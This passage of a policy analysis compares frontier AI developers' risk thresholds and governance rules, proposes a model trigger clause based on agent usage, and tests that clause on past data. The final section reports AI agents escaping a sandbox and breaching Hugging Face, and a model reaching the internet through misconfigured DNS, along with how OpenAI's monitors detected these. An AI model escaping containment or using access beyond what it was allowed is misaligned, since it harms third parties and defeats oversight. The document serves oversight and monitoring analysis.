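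Section 3.1 has a second condition based on use. A Risk Report must cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, and these always include any model Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This resembles a threshold at the first task to reach AL5 on the R&D Automation Index, except that the deployment must also be large. The policy doesn't define "large-scale", and the condition, like AL5, is easy to avoid if a token approval counts as human involvement.

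Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, see the report afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

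The same two officials who judge whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold can also propose changes to the policy, including to the threshold itself. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The trust is a partial check, because since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report.

### The test for a doubling in the pace of progress

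The acceleration threshold is the most developed rate-of-change trigger in any of these texts, and Anthropic may already have reached it. A footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one give 9 × 9 = 81. More generally, if progress runs at r times the baseline rate, then

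yearly scale-up = 9^r

The next table applies this formula to the published estimates. The last column illustrates how large the differences are but does not measure actual growth, because the ninefold baseline is only the policy's example and METR measured benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

| Source of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Yearly scale-up on the example baseline |
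|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | At least 27-fold |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 42-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81-fold |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the Haiku figure and explains that METR's is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The result therefore depends on which models count, and the policy doesn't specify this.

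METR's baseline differs from the policy's, which adds to the uncertainty. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations. METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR warns that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the multiple falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI was already helping with some research by 2025, and removing its contribution would lower the baseline and raise the multiple. METR puts the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3, a range that allows for more than statistical error.

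The policy also requires that the doubling be plausibly due in large part to automated research, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The first condition is easier to meet. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Even if the true share were half that, automation would still explain a substantial part of the acceleration. On the second condition, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

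The threshold is also met if Anthropic does either part of "observe or expect" the doubling. A company that measures 1.9, knows that AI's contribution is growing and sees no obvious obstacle has some reason to expect 2.0. This supports Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, unless the correct baseline is much faster than METR's. The speed-up was also larger than some researchers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

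Anthropic has changed the wording of this test twice. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It explained that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is defensible, but each change also ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. The current wording also replaces fixed dates with a period "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so applying the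 test requires a judgment about when that period ended.

If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would classify it as "highly capable" and would have to obtain at least one external review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Reviewers would see nearly everything and have 30 days to publish their comments. Anthropic would have to delay development only if it had clear evidence that it led every competitor, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had better safety measures than its own.

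An external review can still be useful. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In November, METR treated informal polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

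### Triggers relative to the last assessed model

Early company frameworks had simpler triggers. They required new tests when a model's "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by a set multiple since the last assessment. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the multiple at two. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic chose a multiple of four and a time limit of three months, and extended the time limit to six months in October 2024.

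A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes ln m ÷ ln g years to reach m times its starting value. The next table uses the growth rates in Anthropic's footnote.

| Multiple of effective compute | Time to reach it at 9-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 (Anthropic, 2023 and 2024) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

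Unlike a calendar, a compute trigger therefore makes tests twice as frequent when progress doubles in speed. The last comprehensively assessed model also served as an anchor release. The time limit was meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and fine-tuning, which add little compute. None of these rules would have detected users granting more autonomy to an unchanged model.

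The rules proved hard to follow. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and it concluded that the short interval made teams prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Its first policy also required a sixfold buffer in compute between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous. Anthropic didn't design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and it later acknowledged that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. The missing buffer was more serious than the trivial delay, because a developer that can't estimate how far its model is from a dangerous level doesn't know whether its next round of tests will come in time.

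Anthropic's current policy has replaced the compute multiple with the calendar rule and two judgements. Anthropic judges whether a publicly released model is significantly more capable than models it has already analysed, and whether an internal model is significantly riskier. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new alignment concerns.

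A trigger based on judgement can catch improvements that a compute threshold would miss, but outsiders cannot check whether a new analysis is due. The reference point is also easier to move. A system card can count as a public risk analysis, so each new card may raise the level that the next model has to exceed, and small improvements could add up without triggering a new analysis. The Risk Reports limit this problem because Anthropic must publish one within six months regardless.

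In February 2026 Anthropic was using a firmer reference point, a single named model. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research. The promise of an extra report applied whether or not a model had crossed that threshold.

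### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, a model reaches the "High" level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so these thresholds may be out of date.

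OpenAI's "Critical" test has a clearer baseline than Anthropic's because it names a year, and it reduces the risk of reacting to a single unusual result by requiring a sustained change. But it is triggered very late, since progress could run at four times the 2024 rate without meeting this part of the test. A model could still reach the "Critical" level by performing as a superhuman research scientist.

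The framework also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by adding major features that make the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. A large change to default permissions might qualify, but a gradual change in users' habits probably would not, because the framework refers to conditions of deployment, which OpenAI sets.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if it could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost, and the other if its use has accelerated AI progress substantially from historical rates. A reviewer would find "substantially" hard to apply. The company also sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, meant to warn it before a model reaches either level. These serve the same purpose as an early-warning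 threshold on run length, but they apply to test results rather than usage.

### The EU code and the state laws

The nearest equivalent to a trigger based on usage is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. One example given is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

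Suppose a developer's report assumes that a person approves most of an agent's shell commands. If the share of commands approved automatically then rises from 20% to 60%, the assumption no longer holds, and the developer would find it hard to deny that the report needs an update. If the report never mentioned approvals, the same rise might not contradict anything in it. Whether a rise in autonomy triggers the duty to update therefore depends on how the developer originally explained why the model was safe.

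Measure 1.2 gives developers more scope to use numerical triggers. It requires them to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, which could be based on, for example, training compute, elapsed time, user access or the tools available to the model. An appendix to the code also lists a model's degree of autonomy among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory could therefore use an autonomy indicator as a trigger point without any change to the code, but the code does not require this.

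California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, developers must explain in the framework how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what criteria they use to decide when to update the framework. The developers choose these thresholds and criteria themselves. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows a similar model and takes effect in January 2027.

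| Text | Indicator and baseline | Threshold | Required action | Who decides, and how the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | Time for a generation of progress, compared with 2024 | One fifth, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, under board oversight; OpenAI can amend the framework |
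| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | Pace of AI progress, compared with historical rates | A substantial acceleration caused by use of the model | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies; the company can amend the framework |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | Current facts, compared with the reasons in the last model report | Reasons materially undermined | Update the report and send it to the EU's AI Office | The developer, subject to the AI Office; the developer reviews its own framework at least yearly |
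| California, SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Set by the developer | Follow the framework | The developer, subject to penalties; it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | Its occurrence | Report it within 72 hours | The developer reports to the state; changing the duty takes legislation |

The state laws make a published threshold more binding, but a developer can choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy, and says it did this to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. Mowshowitz regards the separation as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another that reflects its real practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the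 company's lobbying, that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If that is right, the law gives little legal force to the parts of the scaling policy that come closest to a trigger based on granted autonomy.

### How durable voluntary thresholds have been

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. The company also pledged to pause development if it could not make its models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. The current policy replaces it with plans the company expects to carry out on its own, recommendations for the whole industry, and a duty to delay in certain competitive situations.

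Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argues that it can't yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. The first argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before it had suffered this kind of disadvantage from keeping it.

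On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automated research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The company therefore weakened the consequences of a threshold just as the threshold was becoming relevant, though this doesn't prove that the prospect of crossing it led to the rewrite.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the new policy did define the relevant capability thresholds.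 Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, saying the models' risks did not warrant protection against them.

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including four times in the four and a half months after the February rewrite. Some of the changes strengthened the policy. Recent revisions gave the trust more power over external reviews and required the company to say so when it redacts a report. The ASL-3 threshold also led Anthropic to apply stronger protections when it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons.

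In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the current policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can rewrite it at any time. That is a little too strong, since dropping a published threshold hurts the company's reputation, and the published change log makes revisions easy to find. But the record of this one company suggests that voluntary thresholds last longest when they require tests, reports or safeguards that the developer can provide without giving up much. The promise to stop required the largest sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped it before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. A trigger that starts a review demands less of the developer, so it may last longer.

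### Amodei's waiting period and checkpoints

In November 2026 two senior figures at AI companies proposed industry-wide limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

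The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at developing upcoming models. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

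How much this slows progress depends on how long a generation takes. Suppose each model must help build the next and that a full cycle takes T days. A wait of W days then stretches the cycle to T + W and cuts the pace by

W ÷ (T + W)

| Length of a cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
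| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

These reductions are upper limits, because staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule restrains progress more as cycles get shorter, as a speed limit should. Even if AI could design and train a successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow no more than 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. But 26 generations would be far too many for anyone to review properly. The formal review in the earlier example alone takes 30 working days, three times as long as Anthropic's wait.

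The waiting period starts when a model that advances the frontier finishes training and ends two weeks later, even if the company has learned nothing in that time. "Advances the frontier" also needs a definition. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, and whether each would have started a new waiting period depends on how capability is measured.

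According to NDTV Profit's summary of his September essay, Amodei's checkpoints would require evidence that a model reaching a defined capability threshold has specific safety properties before the company could develop it further or deploy it. He considers limits on training compute, or on the use of AI in research, easier to circumvent than assessments of how a model behaves. The fifth of his November principles would similarly require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

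Anthropic has taken one step in this direction by delaying the main training run of its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has to judge its safeguards before it can continue, which the 14-day wait doesn't require. But it hasn't published the standard it will apply, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met that standard.

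Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, is one of the critics of the proposals quoted by Common Dreams. He thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports him on the 14-day version, but less so on the longer one, which could halve the pace of a 90-day cycle.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could win approval for one model after another while continuing dangerously. This is a serious problem for checkpoints, which depend on such judgements. The problem affects a waiting period less, because a developer only has to know when training ended and whether the model is a new frontier model. Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments and audits in principle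 but similarly worries that a company could game them.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He argues that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The politicians Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders reject the approach and want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

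### Pachocki's shared capability limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a shared capability limit and stay within it until they can monitor their models better. Exame (2026) reports that companies would have to agree on how to measure progress and what they must demonstrate before going further. One example he gave is a new alternative to today's systems for monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. No company has agreed to a limit so far.

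One of his proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, so with natural logarithms

perplexity = e^loss

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5, roughly as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely options at each step. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0, but he doesn't know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

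Perplexity has advantages as a shared indicator because it is a single continuous number, it doesn't run out of hard tasks as METR's tests have, and developers can measure it before a model has any users. But small differences matter, because the range Pachocki mentions is only 0.02 wide, a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring the loss on different code could easily change the result by more than that. Companies also train on different data, so they would need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

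The larger weakness is that perplexity reflects the first stage of training. Later training and better tools can make a model much more capable without changing its score at that stage, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures. He attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. METR found nearly the opposite at Anthropic. An acceleration with the causes Pachocki describes might not count under Anthropic's test, but the cause would not matter under a shared capability limit.

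A perplexity limit would be even less sensitive to granted autonomy than the existing frameworks are, because if every user switched to full auto-approval, a finished model's perplexity would not change.

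## Writing a trigger clause and testing it on past data

A trigger binds a developer only if someone other than its author can apply it, so every term that affects the result has to be written down. The example clause below is for an invented coding agent, and no company has adopted it. Its baseline of 25 minutes is roughly the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn lengths in late September 2025. The other numbers are invented, though some follow from calculations shown after the clause.

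### A model clause

1. Indicators. Every Monday the developer calculates two figures from the previous week's interactive sessions. Run length is the 99.9th percentile of the time between a person's input and the agent's next stop (code version RL 2.3). The auto-approve share is the share of sessions in which the agent may act without a person's approval, including modes in which software checks the actions (code version AA 1.4).
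2. Baselines. The run-length baseline is 25 minutes and stays frozen. The anchor release is version 4.0, the last to receive a full review.
3. Absolute trigger. Run length is 37.5 minutes or more.
4. Rate-of-change trigger. Run length is at least 15% higher than four weeks earlier.
5. Version-comparison trigger. The developer gives each new release to a random group of users for four weeks, while another group uses the anchor release. The trigger fires if the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise in auto-approve share is two percentage points or more. Any change to the model, default permissions, tools or run-length limits counts as a release.
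6. Persistence. The two run-length triggers fire when their condition holds in three weekly readings in a row, which span 14 days. The version-comparison trigger fires at the end of the four weeks.
7. Missing data. If the developer cannot calculate a reading, or if it lacks more than 5% of eligible sessions, the reading counts as above the threshold. The developer also counts turns that have a recorded start but no recorded end.
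8. Owner. The head of product risk owns every alarm and has no growth or revenue target. If the post is vacant or the company abolishes it, the chief risk officer becomes the owner.
9. Deadlines. An analyst checks each alarm within five working days. Unless the analyst finds a harmless cause, the owner completes a formal review within a further 30 working days. If the version-comparison trigger fires while a run-length alarm is open, the formal review starts at once.
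10. Decision and default. The owner records the cause, the evidence that the safeguards still work, and a decision. If there is no decision by the deadline, the developer stops widening default permissions, raising run-length limits and adding customers at the highest level of autonomy until the owner decides.
11. Publication. Every quarter the developer publishes the weekly figures and each alarm with its cause and outcome, even if there were no alarms.
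12. Amendment. The board's risk committee approves all changes. A change that makes a trigger less likely to fire takes effect 90 days after publication and does not close an open alarm. Each indicator expires after 12 months unless the committee renews it, but its trigger stays in force until a replacement is working.

### Reasons for the terms

The clause specifies code versions because new code can move an indicator as much as new habits can. It covers only interactive sessions because a figure that combined them with other use would depend on the proportion of each. In November 2025, 64% of Anthropic's sampled API records were directive, compared with 32% of chat conversations, so a combined directive share would have risen whenever traffic moved to the API. Non-interactive use needs its own clause, based on permissions and spending limits, because it has no human inputs to measure the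 time between.

The absolute threshold is 50% above the baseline, a level justified by the time needed to respond. Suppose the developer has tested its safeguards on runs of up to 60 minutes. The check, the review and a fix take 56 days, the three readings take 14, and the wait for the next weekly figure takes up to seven, for a total of up to 77 days. If run length doubles every 118 days, the early-warning formula gives 60 × 2^(−77/118), or about 38 minutes.

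The rate-of-change trigger fires a little before growth becomes too fast for the 37.5-minute threshold. Its limit, a rise of 15% in 28 days, corresponds to doubling in about 139 days. If weekly readings vary by about 4% at random and nothing else changes, a 15% rise will appear in fewer than 1% of weeks.

The two-point margin for new releases comes from the earlier example, in which the developer has tested its safeguards up to an auto-approve share of 25%. The definition of a release is broad because a model's surroundings affect how much people delegate to it. Even when the model class was the same (Sonnet), Anthropic (2026) rated Claude Code sessions 0.26 points higher for autonomy, on its five-point scale, than chat and Cowork conversations.

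The persistence requirement filters out single odd weeks but adds a 14-day delay. The version-comparison trigger doesn't need it, because the interval already allows for chance variation.

What happens by default, if nobody acts, matters more for a product in use than for one awaiting release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process where a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public. If nobody holds the review, the model stays where it is. A trend in usage continues if nobody acts, so the clause has to specify what stops when a review is missed. OpenAI's second check is less firm, since its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" examine the decisions. The clause therefore states who must decide and by when.

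Publishing results for quiet quarters prevents a developer from reporting only when the figures look good, but outsiders still can't verify the figures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), third parties can't check OpenAI's published perplexity values either, because they come from the company's internal code. An auditor with access to the usage records could verify the developer's figures, though the developer would have to pay for the audit and protect users' privacy.

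### Combining several triggers

A developer that watches more indicators will get more false alarms, even if each trigger is well designed. Suppose it checks 12 independent indicators every week, and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its threshold when nothing has changed. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

12 × 52 × 0.01 = 6.24

About 11% of weeks will contain at least one false alarm, and checking more often produces more of them. Anthropic's newest Economic Index data include hourly usage, and a single indicator checked hourly at the same 1% rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

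The developer can require more evidence before an alarm counts. The next table compares five rules for the same 12 indicators. The last column is based on the assumption that a real change gives each affected indicator a 60% chance of exceeding its threshold in any week.

| Rule | False alarms if readings are independent | Indicators affected by the real change | Chance of an alarm within four weeks |
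|---|---|---|---|
| Any indicator exceeds its threshold | 6.2 a year | One | 97% |
| Any indicator exceeds it two weeks running | One in 16 years | One | 65% |
| Any two exceed it in the same week | One in 3 years | Two | 83% |
| One named pair exceeds it in the same week | One in 190 years | Both of the pair | 83% |
| All 12 exceed it in the same week | Practically never | All 12 | 1% |

The "all" rule is useless because it would miss even a change that affected every indicator. The "any" rule suits a trigger that only starts an analyst check. Six false alarms a year, at two days each, take 12 working days, which is less than one formal review. Requiring the condition to hold for two weeks in a row removes nearly all false alarms but misses about a third of real changes in the first month, though it usually catches them later if they last.

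Another option is to keep the "any" rule and make each threshold stricter. The total false-alarm rate stays at 1% a week if each of the 12 indicators has a rate of about 0.08%. If readings are normally distributed, this raises each threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. An indicator that had really risen by three standard deviations would then cross its threshold in 44% of weeks instead of 75%.

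Correlation between indicators concentrates alarms into fewer weeks under the "any" rule, but makes chance alarms more frequent under rules that require agreement. Under the "any" rule, the expected number of alarms stays at 6.2 a year. If all 12 indicators moved in perfect step, they would all raise alarms in the same week, about once every two years. If the two indicators in a named pair have a correlation of 0.5, they exceed their thresholds together by chance about once in 15 years, instead of once in 190.

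Correlation between neighbouring weeks also makes false alarms more frequent. If each indicator's correlation from one week to the next is 0.5, the "two weeks running" rule gives a false alarm about every year and a half instead of every 16 years. A developer should estimate this correlation from its own data before relying on a persistence rule.

A pair is most informative when its two indicators normally move together and the rule requires them to move apart. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience. If auto-approval rises while interruptions fall, growing experience is a poor explanation, and people may have stopped watching. The rule would also produce few false alarms, because two indicators with a correlation of, say, 0.5 will almost never move far in opposite directions in the same week by chance.

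The paired rule can still fire when the cause is benign, because people interrupt less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. It would also miss a case in which people delegate more but interrupt more often because the agent makes more mistakes. A developer should therefore keep its single-indicator triggers and add the paired rule to them.

In the model clause, any one of the three triggers starts an analyst check. When both run-length triggers fire together, the second adds little evidence because both use the same figure. The auto-approval trigger provides more independent evidence, so the clause skips the check when that trigger and a run-length trigger fire together.

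### Testing the clause on Claude Code's longest turns

Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code to test the two run-length triggers roughly. The test treats the published rise as running from exactly 25 to exactly 45 minutes in 100 days, starting in late September 2025. If run length grew by a constant percentage, it reached 37.5 minutes on day

100 × ln(37.5 ÷ 25) ÷ ln(45 ÷ 25) = 69

The absolute trigger fires on day 83, once the figure has stayed at that level for 14 days. With weekly readings on days 70, 77 and 84, it fires on day 84. The result depends on how the figure moves between the two published values, as the next table shows.

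| Assumed path | Reaches 37.5 minutes | Trigger fires | Run length at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | Day 69 | Day 83 | 41 minutes |
| The same number of minutes added each day | Day 63 | Day 77 | 40 minutes |
| Constant percentage growth, with a dip below 37.5 minutes on day 80 | Day 69 | Day 95 | 44 minutes |

If day 0 was 28 September, day 83 was 20 December. The analyst check would have fallen over Christmas, and the formal review would have ended around mid-February. If growth had continued at the same rate, run length would have been about 57 minutes when a fix was ready on day 139, only three minutes below the tested limit of 60. The threshold therefore leaves enough time for a fix, but barely.

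The rate-of-change trigger fires much sooner. Under constant percentage growth, run length rises by 18% every 28 days. If the developer has no figures from before late September, it can make its first comparison on day 28, and the trigger fires on day 42, when run length is 32 minutes. That would have given an analyst about six weeks to study the growth before the absolute trigger fired.

The clause assumes a baseline of 25 minutes. A developer that began measuring in late September and averaged its first eight weeks would have set its baseline at about 29.6 minutes, because growth had already begun. A threshold 50% above that is 44.4 minutes. Run length would have reached it on day 98, and the trigger could not have fired before day 112, in mid-January. By then the longest turns were getting shorter, so the trigger might never have fired. This is a good reason to write the threshold into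 the clause in minutes and justify it by the tested range, not only as a percentage above the measured baseline.

Without the daily figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of these paths is closest to what happened. Anthropic describes the growth as steady, which makes a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump unlikely. But a seven-day average can grow steadily overall and still dip below a threshold for a day, which restarts the 14-day count. The published endpoints don't show how much the figure varies in a normal week, so readers can't use them to estimate how often the clause would fire by mistake. They also don't compare releases, so the version-comparison trigger remains untested.

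The test is also partly circular. The 118-day doubling time behind the 37.5-minute threshold comes from the same months as the test, so the clause could be expected to fire in time. A developer with the full series could set its thresholds on data up to mid-November and test them on the weeks that followed. It should also run the clause on quiet periods, since a test on a known rise can't reveal false alarms. Even then, the result would show only whether the trigger detected growth. To find out whether the growth was a problem, the developer would need records of incidents or failed safeguards.

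### A shorter test on the Economic Index

The share of directive conversations in Claude's chat product was 27% in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. If the January figure is the frozen baseline, a threshold 50% higher is 40.5%, and the trigger never fires. If the threshold is instead a 50% rise in the odds of a conversation being directive, the trigger fires in August, because the odds had risen by 73%. The wording "50% higher" is therefore too vague for a share.

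Requiring a rise to persist is also a problem, because the readings are at least three months apart. If a developer required two readings in a row at least five percentage points above the baseline, the trigger would fire on the November figure, which Anthropic published in January 2026, five months after the August peak. That figure is exactly five points above the baseline after rounding, so the trigger would not fire at all if the clause said "more than five points".

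The classifier also changed between the August and November readings. Under a clause like the model clause above, that would count as a new code version, so the developer would have to run both versions on the same conversations or treat the reading as missing. The Economic Index was not meant to be an alarm, but the test shows that a trend trigger needs frequent readings and a stable classifier before its threshold matters much.

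### OpenAI's replay of a recorded incident

Testing alerts on past events has a recent precedent, though it concerns incidents rather than trends. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sandbox (an isolated environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the system and how the company tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

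Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company carried out the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, when its engineers already knew what kind of behaviour they had missed. The original evaluations ran without OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from switching monitoring on rather than from making it more accurate.

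A live case from September is stronger evidence because no one knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model used a misconfigured name-lookup service (DNS) to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

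The replay measured how quickly the system raised an alert, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. In the actual incident, people had earlier signs and did not stop the tests. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models had reached the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A developer that replays old data through a trigger clause should also give the alert to a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome and see what that person decides.

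One feature of OpenAI's system would also work well for trend triggers. The system's first layer is a set of lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic these classifiers don't flag, because it is still checking whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A developer could similarly run an analyst check in a few randomly chosen weeks when no alarm has gone off. Four such checks a year would take eight working days and give the developer some chance of finding problems that its triggers miss.

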